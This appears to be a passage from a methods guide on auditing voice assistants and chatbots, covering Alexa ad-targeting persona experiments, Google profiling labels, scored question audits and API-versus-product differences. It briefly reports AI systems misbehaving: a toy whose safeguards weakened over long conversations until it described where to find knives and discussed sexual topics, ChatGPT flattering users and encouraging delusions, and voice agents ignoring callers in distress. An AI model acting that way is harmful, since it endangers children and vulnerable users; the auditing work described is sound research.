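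Local traffic can also spoil an experiment that uses several Echos to represent unrelated customers. Speakers on the same network may detect one another, which could lead Amazon to link their accounts. Giving each speaker its own isolated network reduces that risk.

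## Controlled experiments with simulated users

Requests to Alexa can affect the advertisements people later see on other websites. Iqbal and colleagues inferred this from how advertisers treated test accounts, and Amazon then confirmed that records of purchases and songs played through Alexa may inform its advertising. Advertisers typically bid about two to five times as much for Echo users as for the control account. The study's best-known figure, up to 30 times as much, is misleading because it compares one account's highest bids with another's average. The evidence that Google builds profiles from the sound of a voice is much weaker. Researchers who looked for profiling by Siri found none, but they had no data to rule it out.

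### Giving similar accounts different histories

A persona experiment works like a drug trial in which the account's history is the treatment. If advertisers treat the personas differently from an otherwise identical control account, the history is the likely cause.

Keeping everything else equal is difficult. Advertisers bid more before Christmas, and more for some ad slots (the spaces a web page sells) than for others. They can also recognize a visitor by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, or by cookies, small identifying files that websites store in a browser. If two accounts share an address or a browser profile, one account's interests may affect the ads shown to the other.

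Measuring every account before and after the treatment helps with differences that were there from the start. The estimated effect is then

(persona after − persona before) − (control after − control before).

A seasonal fall in prices that affects both accounts equally cancels out.

### Ten Echo owners who didn't exist

Iqbal and colleagues simulated nine customers, each with one interest: connected cars, dating, fashion, pets, religion, smart homes, wine and other drinks, health and fitness, or navigation. Each customer had its own Amazon account, Echo, IP address and fresh browser profile. On 7 December 2021, a program installed the 50 most-reviewed skills in the matching category for each customer and granted every permission the skills requested. A tenth account, the control, had an Echo but no assigned interest.

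On 27 December the researchers used synthetic speech to play the skills' sample commands to the Echos while a router recorded the traffic. Running several accounts with scripted speech and automated browsers raises most of the doubts about Amazon's terms described earlier.

The researchers measured the effect through header bidding, a form of online auction in which a web page collects advertisers' bids inside the visitor's browser, where a script can read them. They worked down a list of popular websites until they found 200 that used prebid.js, the most common software for these auctions. Each persona's browser, logged in to its Amazon account and the Alexa app, visited the sites six times before the spoken commands and 25 times afterwards. All the browsers visited the sites at the same time and from the same location, and the researchers counted only ad slots that loaded for every persona.

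### What advertisers bid

The table shows the bids, in price per thousand views, after the spoken commands, as reported in the 2022 version of the paper. The fourth column, calculated from the study's effect sizes, gives the chance that a randomly chosen bid for the persona was higher than a randomly chosen bid for the control, with ties counted as half.

| Persona | Median bid | Mean bid | Chance of beating a control bid | p-value |
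|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.099 | 0.255 | 71% | 0.002 |
| Connected cars | 0.099 | 0.267 | 68% | 0.003 |
| Religion | 0.120 | 0.323 | 68% | 0.004 |
| Pets | 0.156 | 0.223 | 71% | 0.005 |
| Dating | 0.099 | 0.198 | 68% | 0.006 |
| Fashion | 0.090 | 0.403 | 66% | 0.010 |
| Smart homes | 0.071 | 0.218 | 61% | 0.075 |
| Wine and drinks | 0.065 | 0.313 | 60% | 0.083 |
| Health and fitness | 0.057 | 0.310 | 57% | 0.149 |
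| Control | 0.030 | 0.153 | | |

The p-values come from the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the bids for two accounts together to check whether one account's bids tend to be higher. If there were no difference, a persona's bid would be higher than the control's half the time. The p-value is the probability that the persona's bids would rank at least as far above the control's as they did if both sets came from the same distribution. Because the test uses only the order of the bids, a few enormous ones have little influence, which makes it suitable for these data, where the control's mean bid was five times its median.

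If the nine tests are independent and each has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 per cent. A correction for multiple tests reduces this risk by setting a stricter threshold. Holm's method, for example, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on, stopping at the first value that exceeds its threshold. The sixth value, 0.010 for fashion, is below its threshold of 0.0125, but the seventh, 0.075 for smart homes, exceeds 0.0167. Six of the nine differences are therefore significant after correction.

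The figure of 30 comes from the health and fitness persona, whose bids were not significantly higher overall. Its highest bids were 30 times the control's mean, but its mean and median were only about twice the control's. Bids were so uneven that the control's highest bids may also have been many times its mean. Later summaries did not mention that the figure compares the persona's highest bids with the control's mean. UC Davis, one of the universities involved, wrote that some personas received "up to 30 times higher advertising bids than the baseline persona".

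### The problem of a single control

Each interest had only one account, and the researchers compared all nine with the same control account. The Mann-Whitney test treats every bid as separate evidence, but the bids for one account share its IP address, its browser and any quirk in how advertisers classified it. The control had the lowest median and mean bids, but it would still rank lowest one time in ten if using skills had no effect and the ten accounts differed only by chance.

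The earlier visits make chance a less likely explanation. In the last three rounds before the spoken commands, the control's mean bid was 0.539, the third highest of the ten. In the first three rounds afterwards, it was 0.232, the second lowest. Mean bids also fell for seven of the interest personas, presumably because Christmas had passed, but by less than the control's, and rose for the other two. The estimated effect for health and fitness is the change in its mean bid minus the change in the control's, (0.826 − 0.564) − (0.232 − 0.539), or 0.569.

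This estimate is positive for all nine personas, though only 0.042 for navigation. But all nine estimates depend on how far the control fell, which was 0.307. If the control had fallen by only 0.222, as the dating persona did, the estimates for religion and navigation would have been negative.

If researchers randomly assign one account to the treatment and one to the control, the treated account will rank higher half the time even if the treatment has no effect. Using more accounts would largely solve this problem. With four accounts in each group, there are 70 ways to choose which four receive the treatment, so all four treated accounts would outrank all four controls by chance in only one experiment in 70, on average.

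The study also had three comparison accounts without an Echo, whose browsers had visited popular websites about health, science or computers. Bids differed significantly in only one of the 27 comparisons between these accounts and the Echo personas. Iqbal and colleagues concluded that voice and web data lead to a similar amount of targeting. That is plausible, but finding no significant difference between single accounts is weak evidence that the two effects are equal.

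### What the advertisements revealed

The advertisements are harder to interpret than the bids. The personas received 20,210 advertisements, and the researchers examined the 79 from companies whose skills they had installed and the 255 from Amazon. None of the 79 appeared only to the persona that had the company's skill. Some of Amazon's seemed relevant to the persona that saw them. For example, only the health and fitness persona, which had used an air quality skill, saw an advertisement for a dehumidifier. It appeared seven times over five rounds.

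But only the religion persona saw advertisements for Amazon's Kindle, which appeared 14 times and had no obvious connection with the persona's skills. An advertisement can therefore appear repeatedly to one account and no others for reasons unrelated to that persona's interest. Only the health and fitness persona, which had used a skill about the benefits of essential oils, saw an advertisement for such oils, but this is even weaker evidence of targeting because the advertisement appeared only once.

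The team also recorded 54 hours of music from Amazon Music, Spotify and Pandora on three of the Echos and found 289 audio advertisements. Of the advertisements on Spotify, 9 per cent played for the connected car persona, 51 per cent for the fashion persona and 40 per cent for the control. Some brands, such as the clothing shop Ross, were advertised only to the fashion persona. Each account had a single six-hour session per service, so these differences could easily be due to chance, and Iqbal and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

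### How the information might have reached advertisers

The router captures suggest that most of the information went through Amazon. The Echo used for the navigation persona contacted no other company, yet advertisers bid significantly more for that account. The skills' servers could have passed something on, but they had little that could identify the user elsewhere on the web. The personas had let skills see their email addresses but had used those addresses to log in only to Amazon.

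A few skills connected the Echo directly to advertising and tracking companies, mainly Megaphone and Podtrac, which specialize in audio. Six of these skills neither streamed audio programmes nor played advertisements, so it is unclear why they contacted these companies.

In the 2022 version of the paper, advertising and tracking made up 9.4 per cent of the Echos' traffic. The published version repeats that figure in its text, but its table gives 8.3 per cent. The category is also broad. The address in it that the Echos contacted most often was one that Amazon uses to collect device statistics, which need not involve advertising.

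In the browsers, the researchers found 41 companies syncing cookies with Amazon. Each company identifies a browser by its own cookie, and in syncing, one company sends its identifier to another so that both can recognize the same browser. The identifiers went from the 41 companies to Amazon, and the researchers saw none going the other way, although The Verge reported the finding as Amazon and third parties sharing Alexa data with as many as 41 advertising partners. The 41 companies also synced with 247 others. Syncing makes it easier to exchange data about a person, but it doesn't show that anyone exchanged data from Alexa.

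The 41 companies' median bids were higher than other advertisers' for six of the nine interest personas. The same comparison for the control would be useful, but the 2022 figures for it contain an error. The reported median of other advertisers' bids is 0.352, and the reported mean is 0.066. At least half of the bids must equal or exceed the median, so the mean could not be below 0.176.

### Amazon's reply and its new disclosures

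Amazon disputed the study but confirmed part of it. A spokesperson told The Verge that if a customer asks Alexa to order paper towels or play a song, "the record of that purchase or song play may inform relevant ads". The spokesperson also said that many of the conclusions were "based on inaccurate inferences or speculation by the authors", and that Amazon does "not share Alexa requests with advertising networks".

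These statements are compatible with the higher bids, because Amazon places advertisements on other companies' websites and could use what it knows about a customer without sharing the customer's requests with anyone else. The bids show only that the information had an effect.

Amazon had said that it did not use voice recordings to target advertisements. Iqbal and colleagues argue that many users would see no meaningful difference between a recording and a transcript or record of their requests. That is a fair criticism of the wording, but the experiment doesn't show that the statement was false, because the personas differed in what they requested and the researchers didn't test whether the sound of the voice mattered.

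The study led to clearer disclosures. WashU's *Your smart speaker data is used* explains that neither Amazon's general privacy policy nor its Alexa pages had mentioned using Echo interactions for advertising. After the researchers released the first version of the study, Amazon disclosed this use in its Alexa Privacy Hub and FAQ. Customers also filed a class action based on the study, according to IAPP's *Class-action lawsuit alleges Amazon's Alexa uses voice commands to send targeted ads* (2022).

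Amazon's *Interest-Based Ads* now lists "your interactions with Amazon sites, content, or services" among the information it uses, a phrase broad enough to include Alexa. Customers can turn off interest-based ads on Alexa, according to Amazon's *Manage Ads and Other Suggested Content on Your Echo Devices*. In a new experiment, researchers could give two groups of accounts the same history and turn off these ads for one group.

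### The interests in Amazon's data files

Amazon lets customers request a copy of the data it holds about them. Iqbal and colleagues did so once after installing the skills and twice after using them. The files included advertising interests, which were more direct evidence of profiling than the bids.

After installation alone, Amazon listed electronics and do-it-yourself tools as interests of the health and fitness persona. After the spoken commands, it listed beauty, fashion and video entertainment for the fashion persona, and electronics, tools and kitchen goods for the smart home persona. In the last set of files, it also listed pet supplies for the smart home persona.

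The files don't match the bids well. Of the six personas with significantly higher bids, only fashion had any listed interests. Smart homes and health and fitness had listed interests but no significant increase in bids. Advertisers may have used information that wasn't in the files, or some of the differences in bids may have had nothing to do with Amazon's interest labels.

In response to the last request, Amazon returned no advertising interest file for five accounts, including the control, and a repeat request produced the same result. The researchers couldn't tell whether Amazon had inferred nothing about these accounts or had left the information out. The missing control file is a particular problem because without it nobody can check whether an ordinary Echo owner would have received the same labels.

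*Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) later examined the same question on a larger scale, with ten accounts per persona. The study ran 1,171 experiments with 24,530 queries over 20 months on Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri. The researchers, two of whom had worked on the earlier Alexa study, recorded their own questions, replayed them to the assistants, and then looked at the labels each company assigned to the accounts.

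For Alexa, labels appeared only after shopping-related commands. This fits Amazon's example of ordering paper towels better than the idea that any use of a skill affects advertising. It suggests that a question about a product is more likely to influence advertising than a request for a prayer or a dating tip. It doesn't overturn the earlier result, because Iqbal and colleagues also measured bids, and Amazon may have changed its practices between the two studies.

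### Google's labels for people it knows nothing about

Google shows users some of its assumptions about them, such as their income, education and relationship status, on a page called My Ad Center. These labels are easy to collect but can mislead researchers. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues created 200 Google accounts and left them unused, Google still labelled 195 of them. According to Northeastern University's *Your voice assistant is profiling you*, Google usually labelled the account holder as a homeowner in a relationship, with no children, a moderate or high income and a large employer.

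The labels that followed real activity were often wrong too. Google correctly labelled 70 per cent of the personas designed to seem married, but only 10 per cent of those designed to seem in a relationship. Some labels took days or weeks to change.

These findings cast doubt on an earlier study of whether Google profiles people by the sound of their voices. In *From Speech to Data*, Ma and Chen (2024) first gave Google accounts a web search history suited to an invented person. They then stopped browsing and played "neutral" commands, such as setting and cancelling a timer, to a Google Nest Mini. The synthetic voice was always the opposite gender to Google's label for the account.

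In the example Ma and Chen describe in most detail, two of eight labels changed after about 50 commands. Household income went from moderately high to high, and education went from a high school diploma to a bachelor's degree. They attribute the changes to the voice data because browsing had stopped.

Google may instead still have been processing the earlier searches. The researchers spaced out the commands, so issuing fifty of them also gave Google more time to do this. Some changes had no apparent connection with the latest command. In one case, employment labels changed after the question "what's the capital of Brazil?" An account with the same search history and no voice commands would have helped separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't describe one.

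The gender label is the most direct test of whether Google uses the sound of a voice, and it did not change on established profiles despite the contrasting voice. The other labels also stayed the same when the researchers played about 50 neutral commands to accounts with a history of matching voice commands.

The study's main result, that up to five of eight labels changed, appears to come from a different test, in which the commands were chosen to contradict the profile, for example by suggesting a lower income. Three labels changed after about 50 commands and two more after another 100. This is stronger evidence that Google uses the content of people's commands than that it uses the sound of their voices.

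One result does suggest that Google inferred gender from the voice itself. On a new account with no stated gender, the researchers used a female voice to make ten requests suited to a married man with a well-paid job in finance. Google then labelled the user female, married and employed in finance. But this was only one account, and a random choice between male and female would match the voice half the time. Google also gives four of the account's other labels (a moderately high income, a large employer, home ownership and no children) to unused accounts.

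A better test would split many new accounts into three groups. Two groups would receive identical commands, one in a male voice and the other in a female voice, and the third would receive none. If Google used the voice, the gender labels in the first two groups should differ. The third group would show which labels Google assigns without any voice commands.

### What a data request can miss

Data requests and pages such as My Ad Center reveal labels that outsiders could not otherwise see, but the company decides what to include. A label usually comes without the history of requests to the assistant that produced it, so researchers still need controlled accounts to find its cause. They also need to repeat their data requests, because a label that is missing at first may appear two weeks later.

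When the researchers requested the data from their Siri test accounts, Apple told them it had none, and they found no labels to compare. Apple may not profile people through Siri at all, or it may hold information that it doesn't link to an account in a way that a request can retrieve. Comparing the ads that Siri users receive would give researchers evidence that doesn't depend on Apple's reply.

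## Asking questions and scoring the spoken answers

Researchers testing voice assistants with questions have found serious gaps. In 2016 Siri did not recognize the statement "I was raped", and in 2023 only four of 32 replies to questions about CPR gave spoken instructions. Most recent audits cover text chatbots, and many query the models through an API. Three studies from 2026 found that the same question can get a different answer in the consumer product, so API results can mislead. There appears to be no published audit of Alexa+ or Gemini for Home that scores answers to a fixed set of questions.

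### Designing the test

Testers need to establish the correct answer before they hear the assistant's. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six chatbots about voting in ten American states. They consulted election officials on what voters ask, then compiled a reference answer to each general question from official sources. For each state, they asked 15 general questions and five based on misleading claims, all in both English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers.

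Their scoring guide sorted answers to the general questions into complete, incomplete, outdated and wrong. An incomplete answer got the main point right, but a voter who relied on it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. Of the English answers, 29 per cent were incomplete, outdated or wrong, including 12 per cent that were outdated or wrong.

The wording of a question can decide the result. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), published by the American broadcaster NPR, reports a test in which five chatbots advised three invented voters. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), four gave lists after two or three prompts, often once the user claimed to be in a hurry. A test with one question per conversation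 would have recorded five refusals. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to elicit a particular response and didn't reflect how most voters use ChatGPT.

A synthetic voice repeats a question identically, which makes the answers easier to compare, but a range of human speakers shows whether the assistant recognizes some people's speech better than others'. In either case, testers should keep the assistant's own transcript of the question, because without it they can't tell whether a wrong answer came from a misheard question.

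Generated answers vary from one attempt to the next. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 the same health questions three times by the same route. On average, two answers to the same question shared only 17 to 18 per cent of their cited webpages.

Human raters also disagree, and the raw percentage of answers they agree on can hide how much. Two raters who each pass 90 per cent of answers at random will agree on 82 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this chance agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. If two raters each pass 90 per cent of answers and agree on 90 per cent, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

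Subtle behaviour is especially hard to score. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), two research assistants graded how strongly ChatGPT flattered users or encouraged their delusions. Their scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41. Both agreed more closely with GPT-5, which scored the same replies, than with each other.

Software can help with scoring, but testers have to check its scores. In *Testing the Testers* (2025), Andrés, Fedorov and colleagues compared three commercial tools with human judgements of 60 recorded calls. The tools matched the human verdict between 63 and 87 per cent of the time. Evalion's tool matched most often, but three of the five authors worked at Evalion, so an outside team should repeat the comparison.

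### How many answers are enough

Suppose a tester scores 100 answers and finds five wrong. The observed error rate is 5 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent. With 100 errors in 2,000 answers, the range narrows to about 4 to 6 per cent. Both are 95 per cent confidence intervals from Wilson's formula,

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

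where *p* is the observed error rate, *n* is the number of answers and *z* is 1.96.

The narrower range takes 20 times the work. At 20 seconds per exchange, asking 2,000 questions aloud takes 11 hours. If two raters each spend two minutes scoring every answer, that takes another 133 hours.

Small samples also make rankings unreliable. De la Fuente and colleagues scored 150 English answers from each chatbot and judged 89 per cent complete and correct for GPT-5.5 and 84 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The confidence intervals are about 83 to 93 per cent and 77 to 89 per cent, so their order could easily be due to chance.

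Repeating a question gives less information than asking a new one, because an assistant that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again. If each question gets *m* attempts and the results of any two attempts at the same question have a correlation of *r*, then *n* total answers are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, asking 20 questions five times each gives about as much information as asking 24 questions once each.

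### Health and emergency questions before generative AI

The best-known early audit is *Smartphone-Based Conversational Agents and Responses to Questions About Mental Health, Interpersonal Violence, and Physical Health* (2016), by Miner, Milstein and colleagues. They tested nine statements on Siri, Google Now, Samsung's S Voice and Microsoft's Cortana, using 68 phones. Siri and Google Now responded to "I want to commit suicide" by referring the user to a prevention helpline. Cortana responded to "I was raped" by referring the user to a helpline, but the other three did not recognize the problem.

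A wrong answer matters most if someone acts on it. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) gave 54 people medical problems to raise with Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant, then asked what they would do next. The participants completed only 168 of 394 tasks. In 49 of those, or 29 per cent, the chosen action could have harmed the patient, and in 27 it could have caused death. The harmful share falls to 12 per cent when all 394 tasks are counted, because tasks without an answer count as harmless, although getting no answer can also be dangerous in a real emergency.

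By 2023 the answers were still poor. *Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants* tested eight ways of asking about CPR, the chest compressions given to someone whose heart has stopped, on Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and Cortana. Two emergency physicians rated the 32 replies. Nine replies suggested calling the emergency services. Eleven contained some CPR instructions, but only four gave them aloud, and written instructions are of little use to someone who is giving chest compressions. With only 32 replies, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share with spoken instructions is 5 to 28 per cent, which is low even at its upper end.

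Voice assistants sometimes fail to recognize the question. *Voice Assistants as Consultants for Male Patients with Sexual Dysfunction* reports that Siri recognized 83 per cent of patients' questions, Google Assistant 74 per cent and Alexa 64 per cent, each on its own company's smart speaker. Raters scored 105 answers, judging 57 to be low quality and two to be high quality.

Auditors who score only the spoken words can also miss what appears on a screen. In *Clinical Advice by Voice Assistants on Postpartum Depression*, Google Assistant displayed advertisements in response to five of 14 queries, including one for a luxury treatment centre in Malibu.

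Language models gave better answers to public health questions than earlier assistants did, but not always better referrals. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Responses to Public Health Questions* tested ChatGPT in December 2022 with 23 questions from earlier assistant audits. ChatGPT gave evidence-based answers to 21 of them but named a specific service, such as a helpline, in only five.

### News, and toys that talk

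In *Auditing the Information Quality of News-Related Queries on the Alexa Voice Assistant*, Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos (2021) judged Alexa's answers on both content and sources. They found that answer quality differed systematically between hard news, such as politics, and soft news, such as entertainment. They also found problems with the origin of the information and the credibility of its sources. These problems matter more in speech than on a screen, because a listener has no links to check.

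The largest later test, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), used text. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. They found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, serious sourcing faults in 31 per cent and major inaccuracies in 20 per cent. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

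These assessors had relevant expertise, but their employers compete with AI companies for audiences, and many of the sourcing faults involved the broadcasters' own work. The accuracy figure is less open to this concern about bias, but it isn't an error rate for Gemini for Home, which answers aloud and may search and summarize differently.

The clearest recent evidence from spoken products comes from *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, for which the American consumer group PIRG talked to AI toys. Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy and running on an OpenAI model, told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics in detail. Its safeguards weakened as conversations went on. FoloToy suspended sales, and OpenAI cut off the company's access. A handful of conversations can prove that a product can give such replies, but not how often a child would hear them.

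### Whose speech the software understands

Even a well-informed assistant can't help someone whose speech it doesn't understand. The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of words the software substitutes, omits or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If the software transcribes "turn off the kitchen light" as "turn of kitchen lights", it has made two substitutions and one omission in five words, for a rate of 0.6.

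In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues ran recorded interviews through speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Word error rates averaged 0.35 for 73 Black speakers and 0.19 for 42 white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups spoke identical phrases, so the likely cause was how the software handled sound rather than unfamiliar vocabulary or grammar. The team tested transcription tools on long, informal speech, so the gap might be larger or smaller for short commands to an Echo.

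*Do you understand the words that are comin outta my mouth?* (2019) tested Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant with recordings of 46 people saying the names of common medicines. Alexa understood 53 per cent of the names from people without a foreign accent and 42 per cent from people with one. Siri understood 57 and 49 per cent. Google Assistant did better than both and showed no significant difference between the groups.

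A later paper, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), reported a different kind of error, in which OpenAI's Whisper software invented phrases or sentences. This happened in about 1 per cent of transcriptions, and more often for speakers with aphasia, a disorder that impairs speech. Dialect can also affect the quality of an assistant's answers even when transcription is perfect. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) typed questions to Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, and got worse answers when they used minority dialects of English.

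### Systems that hear distress and ignore it

Newer systems can process sound directly instead of first converting it to text, so they could in principle respond to a speaker's tone. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested whether they do, using the public APIs of OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two of Alibaba's Qwen systems.

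In each of three scenarios, a synthetic caller's words suggested one decision and their voice another. One caller cried while telling an emergency dispatcher that nothing was wrong, a bank customer sounded frightened while approving a transfer of $8,400, and a third caller sarcastically agreed to volunteer at a food drive. Each system took each call five times, plus a calm or sincere version five times as a control. GPT-5.5 wrote the caller's lines after the opening.

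In every run, all four systems ended the crying caller's call and enrolled the sarcastic volunteer. They approved 19 of the 20 transfers requested by the frightened caller. Five runs per system is a small sample, because a system that made a mistake only 55 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of making it in all five. The agreement across systems and scenarios makes the overall pattern much more reliable than any one system's result.

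Most of the systems could detect the emotion when asked. One Qwen system labelled the marked voice correctly in all 20 runs of each test and never mislabelled the control. GPT Realtime 2 and Gemini also usually told the two apart. The other Qwen system often couldn't, and it called the sincere speaker sarcastic every time.

Telling the systems not to rely on the words alone helped in only one scenario. They escalated 15 of the 20 transfers requested by frightened callers, but still hung up on the crying caller in 19 of 20 runs. The researchers didn't test any bank's or emergency service's finished product, which might have its own checks.

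They also asked the systems to identify speakers' accents from spoken passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. GPT Realtime 2 named the speaker's accent in at most one of 15 runs per voice and usually named the country in the passage instead. Five human listeners got 19 of 25 accents right. A system that can't name an accent may still understand the speaker well.

### The model and the product

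Providers permit large automated tests like these through an API, but their consumer products add hidden instructions, filters, search tools and memory that can change the answer.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured how test scores differ between APIs and chat websites. They sent identical questions from nine standard tests to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the website, five times each. They submitted each question by both routes within seconds of each other, and turned off memory and tools where they could.

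The API was more accurate than the products by an average of 3.4 percentage points and more consistent by 2.1. The gap varied widely. On a test of whether the model sides with the user in a moral dispute, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points better through the API. Adding publicly circulated copies of the products' hidden instructions to the API requests only reduced the average accuracy gap, ignoring its direction, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The companies don't confirm which exact model serves each route, so some of the difference may come from differences between the models.

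The gap between app and API answers can reverse from one model version to the next. Pu and colleagues sent 50 patients' questions to OpenAI's models through both ChatGPT and the API. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT asked the user for more information in 76 per cent of its answers, compared with 54 per cent through the API. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 52 per cent for ChatGPT and 77 per cent for the API. The ChatGPT and API answers differed less in their medical concepts than in their style.

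The safety results in Kirgis and colleagues' study also differed between the API and the chat product. In 56 conversations of 20 turns each, a second model played a troubled user, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat product and referred users to outside help far less often. GPT-5 did slightly better through the API. When the team tested the same API endpoint again two months later, its behaviour had reversed. Neither route is consistently safer, so testers can't correct API results by a fixed amount.

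Even the consumer product differs between customers. For *Voice Assistants' Responses to Questions About the COVID-19 Vaccine* (2023), Sossenheimer, Hong and colleagues had smartphone owners ask their own assistants two questions in April 2021. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) automated this approach. Just before the American midterm elections, 160 volunteers installed a browser extension that asked political questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

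With memory on, the answers moved slightly towards the volunteer's party. Memory also increased the variation in the answers' political slant by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The effect is small and the analysis preliminary, but an API test or a new account would not have shown it. The volunteers consented and could hide any part of an answer, but their consent doesn't determine whether the platform's terms allow an extension to collect the answers.

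### The dispute over voting answers

These differences became a public argument in November 2026. The American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a study of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two features of Google Search. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9 per cent of the answers about voting procedures in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9 per cent could mislead a voter. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions were outdated or inaccurate, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

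Anthropic replied that the testers had done part of the work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active. The testers answered that an internal check had found Claude's API and web answers comparable, according to Bot Mutiny's account of NPR's report.

Anthropic's objection has some merit, because people who use Claude see an election banner directing them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information, and an API answer comes without it. The banner gives voters a better chance of finding the right deadline, though it doesn't correct a wrong one. De la Fuente and colleagues also found many faults in Claude's voting answers, but they too used an API, so their results can't settle the question.

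The testers' reply addresses the right point, but how much it proves depends on how many answers they compared. Suppose Claude's true error rate was 33 per cent through the API and 25 per cent on the web. The testers would need about 500 separate answers from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. With only a few dozen from each, the two versions could easily look comparable.

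An almost identical dispute arose in 2024. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* describes an API test in which four of five models were routinely inaccurate. Fortune (2024) reported that a Meta spokesman called the findings "meaningless" because they didn't mirror what people see in a chatbot. For *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, Proof News then tried a handful of the questions on the consumer versions. Meta AI and Gemini gave stock answers that were uninformative but, unlike their API answers, not inaccurate. Meta was right that the product behaved differently, but the API results still mattered to anyone using an app built on the same model.

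Testers must often choose between collecting many answers from a substitute system and collecting fewer from the one they want to audit. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited their website queries to 150 every three hours to avoid burdening the services or triggering bot detection. At that rate, 2,000 answers take 40 hours. Even this pace requires browser automation, which they warn platforms' terms may restrict. De la Fuente and colleagues had no comparable API for Meta's chatbot, so they typed its 400 questions by hand.

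Combining API and product tests can add little precision. Suppose a tester sends 2,000 questions through an API and finds 5 per cent of the answers wrong, then puts 200 of the same questions to the product. Of those 200, 14 are answered wrongly only by the product, six only by the API, and four by both. The product's error rate is therefore 9 per cent, with an interval of about 6 to 14 per cent. Adjusting the full API result by the difference between the two routes also gives 9 per cent, with an interval of about 5 to 13 per cent. The other 1,800 API answers add almost no precision because the uncertainty comes from how few questions the tester could put to the product.

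## How access restrictions change what researchers can find

Access restrictions have left gaps in the evidence about voice assistants, and some of them are now permanent. Google blocked automated sign-in while the *SkillDetective* team was testing its store, so the team tested only about one Google action for every ten Alexa skills. Google has since closed the store. Restrictions on automation hide rare problems more than common ones, because a small sample tested by hand can show how often a common problem occurs but may miss a rare one. If automated testers identify themselves, the company can treat them differently from its customers, but if they don't, they may break the terms of service.

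### Google's block on automated sign-in

Google prohibits automated tools from signing in to user accounts. The *SkillDetective* researchers ran their program on Google's testing page only briefly before Google blocked the method they were using, and they had not found another by the time they published. They tested 54,055 Alexa skills and 5,583 Google actions. They attribute the difference to Google's obstacles, although it also depends on how many apps each store held.

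The researchers flagged 175 of the 5,583 actions they tested, or 3.1 per cent, which probably overstates how common problems were in Google's store as a whole. They tested the children's and health categories first, and at least 149 of the flagged actions were health apps without a medical disclaimer. Because they covered every health action, the actions they didn't test were all in categories where problems were much rarer. A random sample of the same size would have had a margin of error of only about half a percentage point.

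### What testing by hand can replace

To check their program, the researchers also tested 100 randomly chosen Alexa skills by hand. They found violations in 11, nine of which the program had caught. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 11 in 100 is about 6 to 19 per cent, which includes the 11.2 per cent of skills flagged in the full survey. At 15 minutes per skill, 25 hours of manual work would have given roughly the same overall rate as a year of automated testing.

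A sample of 100 is much less useful for finding rare problems. *SkillDetective* found 34 children's skills that collected personal data. A random sample of 100 skills from the whole survey would have a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Choosing all 100 from the children's category raises the chance to about 61 per cent, but the tester would still expect to find only one. When a company forbids automation, outsiders can therefore still estimate how many skills ask for good ratings, but they will miss most of the few that ask children for their names.

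### Blocked crawlers and extra accounts

Lentzsch and colleagues needed about nine days, or roughly 22 seconds per skill, to copy the American skill store. At times the store blocked their crawler and they had to wait. A slow crawl mixes listings from different days, so two skills' ratings may not be comparable if the crawler reached one a week after the other.

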